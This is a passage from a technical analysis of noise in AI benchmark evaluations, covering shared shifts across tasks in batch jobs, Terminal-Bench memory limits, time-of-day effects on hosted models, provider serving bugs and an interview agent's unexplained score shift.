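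The average pass rates by label are also close together. With the detailed prompt they range from 59.5 to 60.3 percent, a gap of 0.8 points, and with the minimal prompt the largest gap is 1.4 points. Independent noise would typically produce a gap of 1.3 or 1.4 points in averages over 14 models. These averages can show only a pattern shared by the models, whereas the summed Q would also detect patterns that differ between models, such as a low pass rate on label 2 for one model and on label 4 for another.

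The two prompts together have a Q of 96.5 on 112 degrees of freedom, an average variance ratio of 0.86. If the true ratio is the same for all the models, its 95 percent interval is 0.67 to 1.14. The upper end implies a ρ of 0.0014 and a shared shift with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. This limit is about as tight as the one from SWE-bench Verified, but it applies only to shifts that follow the run labels.

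### Neighbouring labels

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether runs with adjacent labels, such as 2 and 3, agree more often than runs with labels further apart. Adjacent runs would tend to agree more often if conditions drifted slowly and the labels followed the order in which the runs took place.

The test uses only problems with mixed results. Five runs form ten pairs, four of them adjacent. A problem with one or four passes has six agreeing pairs, and a problem with two or three passes has four, so overall agreement must be between 40 and 60 percent. In the example above, 6 of the 16 adjacent pairs agree, compared with 14 of the 24 non-adjacent pairs.

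Across both prompts, there were 537 cases in which a model had mixed results on a problem. In these cases, adjacent runs agreed 49.7 percent of the time and non-adjacent runs 51.9 percent. Zhou and colleagues shuffled the run labels within each problem 10,000 times and got a p-value of 0.09. Adjacent runs agreed slightly less often than other runs, whereas slow drift would make them agree more often.

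This test can detect patterns that Q misses. If some problems grew easier over time while others grew harder, the column totals might stay level, but neighbouring runs would still agree more than runs further apart. A single bad run in the middle of the sequence, however, raises Q and tends to lower the agreement between neighbours, because a middle run belongs to two of the four adjacent pairs but only two of the six others.

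### What a label means in a batch job

Both tests are less convincing because the run labels don't correspond to separate passes through the problems. Zhou and colleagues sent each model's requests for one prompt as a single batch job, which a provider completes on its own schedule. Labels 1 to 5 distinguish otherwise identical requests in that job.

According to Anthropic's guide *Batch processing*, the system can handle requests concurrently and in any order. Most batches finish within an hour, but they may take up to 24. According to OpenAI's *Batch API*, results may be in a different order from the requests, so users should match them by an identifier. The order of the results file therefore can't replace a record of when each request ran.

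Suppose a bad hour lowers the success probability of 99 of the 495 requests by 10 points. The model's average score drops by 2 points, or two standard errors, whatever the order of processing. The order decides whether the labels reveal it:

| Order of processing | Requests affected | Effect on the label scores |
|---|---|---|
| One label after another | All 99 with one label | That label drops by 10 points |
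| One problem after another | All five runs of about 20 problems | Every label drops by about 2 points |
| Random | About 20 with each label | Every label drops by about 2 points |

Cochran's Q would probably detect the first case but could not detect the other two. With problem-by-problem processing, the affected problems would look harder than they are, but the run labels would not differ. A shift that lasts for the whole job also affects all run labels equally.

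Each model ran a separate job for each of the two prompts, so comparing its two scores gives a rough check for such shifts. For 11 of the 14 models, the scores differ by at most 2.2 points, and independent noise would give a typical difference of about 1.4. The other three scored higher with the detailed prompt, by 3.6 points (Qwen-Turbo), 5.1 (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and 5.8 (Gemini 2.5 Flash), more than three standard deviations in each case. The prompt is the obvious explanation, but its effect can't be separated from a shift between jobs because each model ran only one job per prompt. The similar scores of the other 11 models are only mild evidence against such shifts, because the paper lists a single access date for each model and both jobs may have run under the same conditions.

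Tests based on run labels can also miss cached answers. If a provider stored a model's first answer and returned it for all five requests, the five results would be identical and every label would have the same score. Zhou and colleagues note that this would push v toward zero and the ICC toward 1, and that only Qwen-Turbo, with an ICC of 0.95, comes close. This is evidence against widespread caching. A cache that affected a fifth of the problems would be much harder to notice, since models gave the same result five times on most problems anyway.

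Evaluators can also cause this problem. Inspect, the evaluation framework that METR adopted, can store model answers to save money. According to UK AISI's *Caching*, a page of its documentation, Inspect includes the repetition number in the key for each stored answer, so repetitions within an evaluation stay distinct unless the user turns this off. But stored answers last a week by default. If someone repeats the whole evaluation three days later with the cache on and the same settings, repetition 1 can receive the answers stored for repetition 1 of the first session, and the two sessions will seem to agree perfectly.

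Results can also depend on when LeetCode judges a program. About 7 percent of the programs failed by exceeding LeetCode's time limit, and Zhou and colleagues point out that identical code can pass on one submission and time out on another. A slow period on LeetCode's servers would therefore shift results for all the programs judged during it, but the run labels would reveal this only if programs with the same label were submitted together.

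### Timestamps and interleaved requests

Zhou and colleagues write that a study meant to test independence should record the time of each request or interleave requests deliberately, and that theirs did neither. With recorded times, an analyst can replace the labels with real periods:

1. Subtract each problem's pass rate from its results, which leaves the run noise.
2. Average the noise of all the requests in each period, for example each hour.
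3. Shuffle the times among the requests for each problem, recalculate the averages, and repeat many times. If the real averages vary more than nearly all the shuffled ones, the noise is shared within periods.

Timestamps are not enough if the evaluator sends all five requests for a problem within the same minute. A temporary drop in performance then lowers all five results, and step 1 subtracts this effect along with the problem's difficulty. The evaluator therefore has to spread each problem's requests over the periods. A simple way is to send them in blocks, each containing every problem once in random order, and to start each block only after the previous one has finished. The block number is then a run label that shows when the run took place, and Cochran's Q tests for shifts between periods.

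To compare two models, the evaluator should also mix their requests within each block, so that both face the same conditions. Researchers who measure the speed of cloud software have done this for years. *Duet Benchmarking* (2020) cites work by Abedi and Brecht showing that the order of trials can change an experiment's conclusions, with random ordering as the remedy. *A Case Study on the Stability of Performance Tests for Serverless Applications* (2021) used randomized interleaved trials for the same reason.

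Blocks need not cost much more. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge half price for batch jobs, and both record when a job was created and when it finished. For each model and prompt, Zhou and colleagues could have submitted the five runs as separate batch jobs at different times and kept the discount. With 14 models and one prompt, Cochran's Q would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a variance ratio of 1.6, or a shared shift with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If the five jobs had run on five different days, the test would also have covered differences between days.

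Two recent studies each lack one part of this design. In *Everything but the Software* (2026), the software shuffled the order of five experimental conditions and recorded start times internally, but the published file of 5,372 attempts has no time columns, so readers can't use it to check for drift. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) compares agents task by task, but some of the conditions ran at least a day apart. The paper acknowledges that this pairing cannot remove drift common to a whole period.

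*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) comes closer. It records the dispatch time of all 320 requests and balances their positions in the schedule across the conditions it compares. Checks against dispatch order found no sign of drift. But the experiment was short because eight requests ran at once. Outside conditions had little time to change, which helps the comparison but means the experiment reveals little about how results would differ on another day.

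The run labels in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, a study of judge models, correspond to real times. Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent the same 100 ranking requests in ten time windows, five on each of two days and at least two hours apart. The median share of identical rankings was 0.805 for pairs of windows on the same day and 0.800 for pairs on different days. They also divided the ten windows into two artificial "days" of five in all 252 possible ways, and 98 percent of the divisions gave a difference at least as large as the real one. The day therefore made no visible difference to how often rankings matched. Testing for a shared shift would require the average score in each window, which the share of matching rankings does not provide.

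## Terminal-Bench 2.0: tasks that share machines

Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives an agent a command line and 89 tasks, such as compiling old software or training a small model. Each task runs in a container, an isolated software environment with its own allotment of memory and processor time. Many containers run at once on the same machines, so unrelated tasks can still fail together. In February 2026 Anthropic's engineers measured how much the machines alone can change the score. Most of the effect was a bias that stays the same from run to run, which does not make noise dependent across tasks.

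### How a memory limit ends a task

The experiment began when the engineers noticed that their scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6 percent of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

The cause was the way their cluster enforced memory limits. Container software has two memory settings, the amount it reserves in advance and the hard limit at which it kills the container. Terminal-Bench recommended one amount per task, and the engineers had used it for both settings. Suppose that amount is 4 gigabytes, and the agent's program needs 3 except for one second when it needs 4.2. The system kills the container in that second, and the task fails even if the agent had almost finished. The official leaderboard used a service that allows brief excesses, so the same attempt would have continued there.

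When the two settings are equal, a kill depends only on memory use inside that container, so kills should be about as independent across tasks as the agent's other failures. More headroom can make them less independent. Suppose 16 containers share a 64-gigabyte machine, with 4 gigabytes reserved for each, and each may use up to 12. Together they could demand 192 gigabytes. Their peaks will rarely coincide, but when they do, one task can use memory that others need. Headroom may therefore cause a few failures that are shared across tasks, although it prevents many needless ones.

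### Six resource settings

The engineers ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold on the same tasks at six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8 percent under strict enforcement to 2.1 percent with three times the specified resources and 0.5 percent with no limit. The score rose by 6 points over the whole range (p < 0.01).

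Most of this rise came above the threefold setting. Up to that point, the score changed only within the noise (p = 0.40), because most of the agents that crashed were not heading toward a correct solution. From threefold to unlimited resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points of that rise would have come from something else.

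The engineers explain that generous limits make other methods possible. On bn-fit-modify, a task about fitting a statistical network to data, some models first install a large set of data-science libraries. Under a tight limit, these models run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models program the mathematics directly, which needs little memory.

The p-value of 0.40 is weak evidence that threefold headroom leaves the score unchanged. The published figures imply a rise of about 2 points with a standard error slightly over 2, so the true effect could range from a small loss to a gain of about 6 points.

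In a follow-up on SWE-bench, Anthropic's engineers varied memory up to five times the baseline on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Scores again rose with memory, but only by 1.54 points, as expected for tasks that need less memory. If the noise per problem was similar to Devstral-2's on SWE-bench Verified, this gain is about twice its standard error of roughly 0.76 points. If each setting ran in its own session, session shifts of just half a point would make the gain statistically insignificant, and Anthropic does not report whether the settings ran side by side. Scores rose steadily across the settings, which makes a real effect more likely than the endpoints alone would.

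### A constant bias and a varying shift

Repeated runs at one setting would not reveal the 6-point difference, because a strict memory limit lowers the success probabilities pᵢ by the same amount in every run. The faulty unit tests in SWE-bench Verified have the same effect.

Time limits have a similar effect. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, tested agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold. Most of the gap disappeared when the limits were 32 times as long. Comparing two agents under the same limit does not cancel this bias, because the slower agent loses more points.

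Conditions that change between runs widen the true spread of scores. Anthropic's engineers say that factors such as cluster health, the number of tasks running at once and network speed can influence results. If one of these is worse on Tuesday than on Monday, it shifts the scores of Tuesday's tasks in the same direction.

Suppose an outage causes 5 percent of the tasks in a run to fail, and the agent would have solved half of them. The score drops by 2.5 points, or about two tasks out of 89. The effect on the spread depends on how often such outages happen. The table assumes a noise variance v of 0.073, which is typical of Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, and gives all figures in percentage points.

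| Runs with an outage | Average loss | SD of the shared shift | SD of a run's score, 89 tasks | SD of a run's score, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| One in five | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Half | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| All | 2.5 | 0 | 2.9 | 1.2 |

The spread in scores between runs widens most when an outage affects half of the runs, by 9 percent with 89 tasks and by 44 percent with 500. An outage in every run lowers the average score most but doesn't add to the spread. Terminal-Bench has few enough tasks, 89, that their own noise hides most of the effect.

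A slow model service can have the same effect as an outage, even if no container crashes. In the tests by Buchanan and colleagues, more than half of failed attempts ran out of time. The share was 18 percent with Google's Gemini CLI scaffold and 68 percent with Anthropic's Claude Code, so an hour of slow responses could lower some agents' scores much more than others'.

Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because response times depend on traffic. They call this anecdotal and had not quantified it. They advise running public evaluations at several times and on several days. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.6, which Buchanan and colleagues cite, describes 5 to 15 attempts per task in staggered batches, with a memory ceiling at three times the reserved amount.

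Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and given every task an eight-hour time limit. Leading models now rarely or never run out of time, so a slow service should cause fewer failures. Claude Sonnet 5, which uses far more tokens than Opus 5, still sometimes reaches the limit.

### Terminal-Bench's error bars

The Terminal-Bench leaderboard for version 2.1 lists 13 entries with margins of 2.0 to 2.9 points, based on five attempts per task. Published descriptions of these margins disagree. According to Messing, they come from the spread of attempts within each task. Wang describes them as the spread of whole-run scores. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark that reports intervals meant to be comparable with Terminal-Bench's, also uses five whole-run scores S₁ to S₅:

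margin = 1.96 × SD(S₁, …, S₅)/√5.

This formula includes a shift that changes between runs, as long as the attempts counted as one run took place at about the same time. A formula based on the spread within tasks leaves out nearly all of that shift.

The published margins fit Messing's description much better. A standard deviation estimated from five scores is uncertain by more than a third of its value, so 13 margins calculated from whole-run scores would typically range from about 1 to 4 points. The published margins average 2.5 points and vary by only about a tenth of that. The leaderboard therefore almost certainly adds up the variances of separate tasks, as RecurSciBench does, and assumes that run noise is independent across them.

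The leaderboard's figures must be 95 percent margins rather than standard errors, although the leaderboard doesn't specify which. A standard error of 2.5 points would require a v of 0.28, but the variance of a pass-or-fail result can't exceed 0.25. A 95 percent margin of 2.5 points gives the v of 0.073 used above.

Wang calls the intervals incorrect because they leave out the uncertainty from sampling tasks. For an agent with a 70 percent pass rate, including it would raise the margin of error from 2.5 points to about 8.

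Most neighbouring entries on the leaderboard cannot be reliably told apart. In Messing's reanalysis of 22,198 attempts on version 2.0, the published intervals separate 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models, but his wider intervals, which also allow for differences between scaffolds, separate none. A forum post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, resampled the tasks and found 24 of 25 neighbouring entries within noise of each other.

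Shared noise matters much more for the published margin than for the wider one. A session shift with a standard deviation of 1 point would raise the correct margin from 2.5 to 3.2 points for these 89 tasks, but only from 8.1 to 8.3 points for new tasks. The entries are dated from 1 May to 17 June 2026, so each may have its own shift, which would also affect comparisons between them.

### What failure logs can reveal

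A log of infrastructure failures can reveal an outage that is hard to detect from the scores. Suppose such failures normally affect 0.5 percent of tasks, the rate Anthropic found without resource limits. Two runs of 89 tasks would have about one failure between them. An outage that makes 5 percent of tasks fail would add four or five failures to one run. Five failures would occur by chance in only about one in 10,000 runs, whereas a 2.5-point drop in the score is within ordinary variation. If the log also records times and machines, evaluators can check whether the failures happened together.

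Error labels are weaker evidence of causes. simonw (2026), in *Terminal Bench 2.0*, tallied 10,947 attempts from 27 leaderboard submissions. Of the 1,718 errors, 92.9 percent were agent timeouts, and all other errors affected only 1.1 percent of attempts. But a timeout gets the same label whether the agent chose a slow method, the model service responded slowly or a neighbouring container was using the processor. Some faults produce no error, as when a download fails and the agent uses a worse method instead.

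Infrastructure may fail more often than the small number of other errors suggests. When Buchanan and colleagues analysed how attempts ended, they excluded about 27 percent of the original attempts because of infrastructure failures such as crashed containers and interrupted model services. They kept attempts that timed out and graded whatever the agent had left behind, and 11.8 percent of these passed. The leaderboard submitters may have had more stable systems or repeated broken attempts before uploading their results.

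Excluding failed attempts biases the score unless they would have succeeded as often as the others. If an evaluator drops a share f of the attempts, the remaining average is too high by

f × (pass rate of the kept attempts − pass rate the dropped attempts would have had).

With 27 percent dropped and a 10-point difference in pass rates, the bias is 2.7 points. Such a difference is likely if tasks that run long or use a lot of memory both crash more often and are harder to solve. In the outage example, the killed tasks would have had a pass rate of 50 percent. If the rest have a pass rate of 70 percent, dropping the killed tasks makes the score 1 point too high, while counting them as failures makes it 2.5 points too low.

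Repeating the killed tasks avoids both errors if an outage killed them, but not if the agent's own choices did. Suppose an agent on bn-fit-modify installs the large libraries half the time and crashes, and otherwise solves the task with a program that uses less memory. Its success rate under that memory limit is 50 percent. If the evaluator drops or repeats every crashed attempt, the recorded rate becomes 100 percent. Such a crash should count as a failure, even though its log entry may look the same as one from a faulty machine.

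Evaluators handle missing results in different ways. In RecurSciBench, Xu and colleagues exclude tasks without a valid run from the average. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because of infrastructure difficulties. A score of 70 percent on 477 problems could correspond to between 66.8 and 71.4 percent on all 500. Epoch AI normally publishes a score only once no errors remain. But when it compared companies that host the same open models, it retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers, because it also wanted to measure the hosts' reliability.

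## Hosted models queried at different hours and days

Most evaluators query the leading models by sending requests to the provider's servers through an API. The provider chooses which machines answer, how many requests those machines handle at once and which serving software they run. A change in any of these can alter the answers without causing an error, so it won't appear in an error log. If answers get worse at certain hours or on certain days, all the tasks in a session are affected together.

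One research team reports daily and weekly cycles in GPT-4o's accuracy, while two others found that the hour or day of a request made almost no difference. The teams' figures conflict much less than their conclusions, and none of them are good evidence of a regular cycle. Irregular changes, such as serving faults and differences between accounts, seem to be the larger risk, and a search for regular cycles can easily miss them.

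### One physics question every three hours

*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) tested one fixed version of GPT-4o from 5 August to 31 October 2025. Every three hours, the model answered the same German Physics Olympiad question ten times, for a total of 6,930 answers. The question lists four statements about batteries and light bulbs, only one of which is correct. The model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it correctly selected or left out. Its average score was 0.632, and the standard deviation of single answers was 0.260.

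Tschisgale and Wulff averaged each group of ten answers and looked for cycles with a Fourier analysis, which breaks a series down into regular waves. Six waves stood out, with periods from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days, and they attribute 20.3 percent of the variance of the averaged series to these waves. None has a period of 24 hours. They suggest that a daily rhythm changes over the week, which would produce waves of 21 and 28 hours instead. The analysis found waves of 21.0 and 30.9 hours.

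The published amplitudes do not fit a share of 20 percent. A wave of amplitude A has a variance of A²/2, and the six amplitudes lie between 0.0144 and 0.0165, so the waves have a combined variance of about 0.0007. That is 10 percent of the series' variance, which is about 0.0069 based on the published figures. The 20 percent comes from summing the squared amplitudes without halving them. Either the share is double what it should be or the listed amplitudes are too low.

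The total variance of the series offers a way to check both readings. The mean of ten independent answers has a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.0068, and real cycles would add to that:

| Variance of the cycles | Expected variance of the averaged series |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0068 |
| 0.0007 (amplitudes as listed) | 0.0074 |
| 0.0014 (share as published) | 0.0080 |
| Observed | 0.0069 |

With about 700 time points, chance can move the observed variance by about 0.0004. The series therefore varies about as much as it would if GPT-4o's performance never changed. Cycles could still contribute 0.0007 to the variance, but the total variance would have to be clearly larger for the published share to be correct.

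Finding six peaks is also unremarkable, because the analysis tests about 87 frequencies, each at the 5 percent level. About four should pass by chance, and six or more would pass about one time in four. The 30.9-hour wave is nearly two steps of the frequency grid away from the predicted 28 hours, which Tschisgale and Wulff attribute to the limited resolution of their analysis.

Even small cycles would matter if tasks shared them. A variance of 0.0007 is only 1 percent of the variance of a single answer, but the resulting correlation of 0.01 between tasks' noise would multiply the variance of a 500-task average by six. Data from one question cannot show whether tasks share these cycles. For example, if GPT-4o tended to select more statements at busy hours, its score would usually fall on this question, which has one correct statement, and rise on a question with three. Finding a shared shift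 would require sending many questions at each of the same times.

The series contains some evidence against slow changes. It has no significant trend, and its weekly averages stay close to the overall mean. Each full week has 560 answers, and its average has a standard error of about 1.1 points on a 100-point scale, so a fault that lowered the score on this question by five points for a whole week would probably have been visible in the weekly averages.

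### The clock in fifty thousand answers

Between March and May 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues put questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five times through the API and five times through the ordinary chat interface (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). Scores averaged 3.4 points higher through the API. (A different Wang wrote *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.)

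As a side check, they tested whether correctness depended on the time of the request, using 50,173 answers with recorded times. For each model, they fitted a regression with a separate term for every question on each interface, which removes lasting differences in difficulty and leaves run noise. They then added either 24 hour-of-day terms or seven day-of-week terms and measured how much more variance the regression explained. Hour of day added between 0.02 and 0.11 percent, and day of week added at most 0.04 percent.

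These shares are too large to dismiss on size alone. In the 500-task example, the variance of the average doubles if just 0.2 percent of the run noise is shared across tasks. The published shares are fractions of the total variance, most of which comes from differences in difficulty. For GPT-5.3 Instant, run noise makes up only about a quarter of the total, so 0.11 percent of the total is about 0.4 percent of the run noise. A real shift of that size would triple the variance of a 500-task average.

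Chance alone would produce shares of this size, which is the better reason to dismiss them. Twenty-four hourly averages always differ a little, and a regression with 23 free terms fitted to about 7,000 answers explains about 0.3 percent of the variance even when the data are pure noise. The chance columns in the table below are new calculations from the published sample sizes, scores and agreement between runs. All figures are percentages of total variance.

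| Model | Hour of day, reported | Hour of day, by chance | Day of week, reported | Day of week, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
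| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If a regular time-of-day pattern accounted for 0.2 percent of run noise in every model, the reported shares would be about 60 percent higher than the chance values, but on average they are about 10 percent lower. A time-of-day pattern strong enough to double the variance of a 500-task average is therefore unlikely, unless the repeated answers to each question were collected in the same hour and the question terms absorbed the effect.

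The regression can detect only patterns that repeat. If a model performed badly on one Sunday afternoon in March, the hourly terms would average that afternoon with the same hours on every other day of the study. An error bar for a benchmark score must also cover such one-off changes, and the relevant evidence for them is how much whole runs differ from each other.

### Runs and accounts that differ

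Wang and colleagues estimate the standard error of the gap between API and chat interface scores in two ways. The first uses a model in which answers are independent given each question's difficulty, and the second uses the spread across five runs. On 133 fill-in-the-blank sentences from WinoGrande, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19.0 points lower in the chat interface than through the API. The standard error of that gap is 1.6 points by the first method and 4.9 by the second. The second figure implies that the gap in a single run had a standard deviation of about 11 points, or 15 of the 133 tasks.

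The same comparison is possible for nearly every model and benchmark in the study. Two runs disagree on a task with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the published disagreement rate is the noise variance v. This v gives a variance ratio for the gap in each comparison, with these averages:

| Answers | Comparisons | Average variance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 6–10 March | 10 | 4.7 |
| ChatGPT, 6–13 May | 6 | 0.7 |
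| ChatGPT, 24 May | 2 | 1.9 |
| Claude and Gemini, all dates | 43 | 1.4 |

With independent noise, the average of ten such ratios would exceed 1.4 only 5 percent of the time, so chance cannot explain the observed 4.7. The ChatGPT runs from early March contained large shifts that many tasks shared. The evidence is much weaker for Claude and Gemini, since the average drops to 1.0 without the three highest of the 43 ratios.

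The software sent each question to the API and the chat interface within seconds of each other. A change that affected both equally would have cancelled out in the gap between them, so these shifts came from only one of the two. The chat interface is more likely, because ChatGPT's answers there were less consistent from run to run. The cause might be the accounts, the browser software that typed in the questions, or the way OpenAI served the chat product. An evaluator who uses only the API may never see shifts of this size.

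The account used to query a hosted model may also affect scores. Wang and colleagues ran 200 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, three times on each of three accounts per provider. The ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9, 90.7 and 93.8 percent. A chi-squared test gave p = 0.08, and the paper reports no reliable difference between accounts. But that test uses the binomial variance, which is too large when every account gets the same questions. With the run noise implied by the published agreement rate, p falls to about 0.001. The Claude and Gemini accounts differed no more than expected by chance. If an evaluator uses a single ChatGPT account for each run but changes accounts between runs, a three-point difference between accounts becomes a shared shift between runs.

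### A replay without a same-day baseline

Zhu and Zhang sent a judge model 100 ranking requests and repeated them a day later, byte for byte. They had decided in advance that at least 99 rankings must match, but only 78 did. They called the problem "overnight drift", which led them to send ranking requests in ten time windows over two days in a later experiment.

That reading assumed that the rankings would have matched if Zhu and Zhang had repeated the requests on the same day. The later experiment tested this and found that only about 80 percent of rankings matched even within a day. The original match rate of 0.78 lies within the range for pairs of windows on the same day, so Zhu and Zhang withdrew the term. A repetition over five days, with 2,500 requests, gave match rates of 0.815 within a day and 0.810 across days. For models from four providers, the rates were between 0.74 and 0.88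 within a day and almost exactly the same across days.

Part of the disagreement arises because each request asks for a ranking of ten solutions, and one swapped pair makes the whole ranking count as a mismatch. In the original replay, the top-ranked solution stayed the same 95 percent of the time, and pairs of solutions kept their order 98.6 percent of the time.

The amount of noise varied somewhat between days. In the five-day repetition, agreement within a day ranged from 0.78 to 0.825, a wider spread than Zhu and Zhang had allowed for in advance. Nothing they recorded predicted which day would be least stable. An error bar based on v measured on one day may therefore be slightly wrong on another, even if run noise is independent.

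These results are good evidence against steady drift in individual answers, but almost no evidence about a shift shared across tasks. For pass-or-fail results, a session shift with standard deviation s lowers agreement between sessions by 2s². If s is two percentage points, agreement falls by 2 × 0.02², or 0.0008. The 95 percent interval for the difference in the five-day repetition runs from −0.01 to 0.03, so a shift large enough to make the error bar on a 500-task average badly wrong could easily go undetected.

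### Batch size and rounding

Identical requests can get different answers within minutes because computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of additions. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

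Many people assumed that the order varies at random inside the graphics processor. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, argues otherwise. Its test program multiplies the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and gets exactly the same result every time. The variation comes from other users, in four steps:

1. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together.
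2. The number of requests in the batch depends on how busy the server is.
3. The programs that do the arithmetic may divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding.
4. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, the changed rounding can reverse their order, and the answers diverge as they did on SWE-bench Verified at temperature 0.

Willison, a software developer, quotes the article's conclusion that varying load is the main reason hosted models are unpredictable, whether they run on graphics processors or other chips.

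An experiment on a private server supports part of this account. Zhu and Zhang ran an open model with software designed to make results independent of batch size. On a quiet server, 98.7 percent of its valid rankings matched, but only 89.3 percent did with eight other request streams running, so disagreement rose more than eightfold. This shows that load can destabilize answers, but the software should have prevented the effect if batch-dependent rounding were the whole explanation. Zhu and Zhang also warn that the test does not identify the cause of the variation on commercial servers.

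Server load affects all the tasks in a run, but the changes it causes through rounding can cancel in the average, like the early divergences on SWE-bench Verified. Suppose a busy server changes the outcome of 20 tasks out of 500. If each change is as likely to turn a failure into a pass as the reverse, the average effect on the score is zero, with a standard deviation of √20/500, or 0.9 points. This is independent noise, which v already includes. Load would cause a shared shift only if it made answers worse on the whole.

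Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that this could happen if a provider under pressure saved computing time by shortening prompts or switching to a compressed version of the model, which would lower quality somewhat. No one has shown that OpenAI did so with GPT-4o. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, Anthropic denies ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

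Slow responses are a more certain way for load to hurt many tasks at once. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent requests to several providers every hour for five days. Response times for Llama 3.1 405B, hosted by Together AI, ranged from 6.5 to 450 seconds. Those for Gemini 1.5 Pro varied far less, with a standard deviation of only 4 percent of the mean. Delays like these can lower scores on a benchmark with time limits, such as Terminal-Bench 2.0, but only lengthen the wait for someone asking a single question.

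### Faults that lower many answers at once

The September 2025 postmortem describes three separate bugs that all lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and made the system choose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback.

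The routing bug was at its worst during one hour on 31 August, when it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. How much that would have disturbed an evaluation depends on how the system chose the affected requests. Suppose each task consists of one request, and a misrouted request lowers the chance of success by 10 points:

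| Routing | Average loss (points) | SD of the shared shift between runs in that hour (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each request | 1.6 | 0 |
| The same for the whole run | 1.6 | 3.7 |

With separate routing, every run in that hour loses about the same amount. If the system sends all of a run's requests to the same kind of server, 16 percent of runs lose 10 points and the rest lose nothing. The shared shift would then be about three times as large as the independent noise in the 500-task example. Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm's blog, reports that the routing was "sticky" and that about 30 percent of people using Claude Code got at least one degraded response. Stickiness matters less for agents that make many requests, because with 40 requests per task, nearly every task would include at least one misrouted request even with separate routing.

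The corrupted outputs affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. Tschisgale and Wulff advise researchers to spread their requests evenly over a full week, which would average out any daily or weekly cycle. This would not have helped here, because a whole week of Sonnet 4 runs could fall within the fault. The daily scores might then have agreed closely but all been too low.

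Testing two models at the same time does not guarantee the same conditions, because models from the same company can run on different servers with different faults. On 30 August, this bug still affected Sonnet 4 but no longer affected Opus 4, so a simultaneous comparison would have made Sonnet 4 look worse than it was.

Evaluators can sometimes correct for such a fault afterwards if they have recorded the time of each request. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September and marked the problem as resolved on 17 September. Someone who had tested Opus 3 before 12 September would have had no warning when the scores came in. Such episodes also recur. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on another Anthropic postmortem, about Claude Code, after some heavy users had complained of worse performance and cancelled their subscriptions.

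## Repeated sessions and shared graders: when a whole batch moves together

Faults at a model provider can shift all the results of a session, but sessions also differ for reasons that nobody has identified. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, found an unexplained shift in an agent that was already in use. Reruns of fixed benchmarks give less reason for concern, though few cover enough sessions to support firm conclusions. Grading standards can change too, so graders need as much scrutiny as agents.

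### An agent that changed without a logged cause

The agent, Zara, conducts job interviews by voice and video for the recruiting firm micro1. Three human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026 on a nine-part checklist that includes response delay, interruptions and audio quality. The recordings form 14 batches, roughly one per fortnight, most with between 68 and 335 recordings. The main measure is the average of the nine parts, expressed in standard deviations of the scores of single recordings.

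The firm's code log shows three releases that changed the agent's behaviour, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. The largest step in the scores, 0.34 standard deviations, does not coincide with any of them. It falls between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the April release. Zhang and Esposito offer three explanations that their data cannot distinguish. Someone may have changed a setting outside the code repository, the provider may have updated the model under the same name, or the mix of candidates may have changed. Only the first two could happen on a fixed benchmark, where every session has the same tasks.

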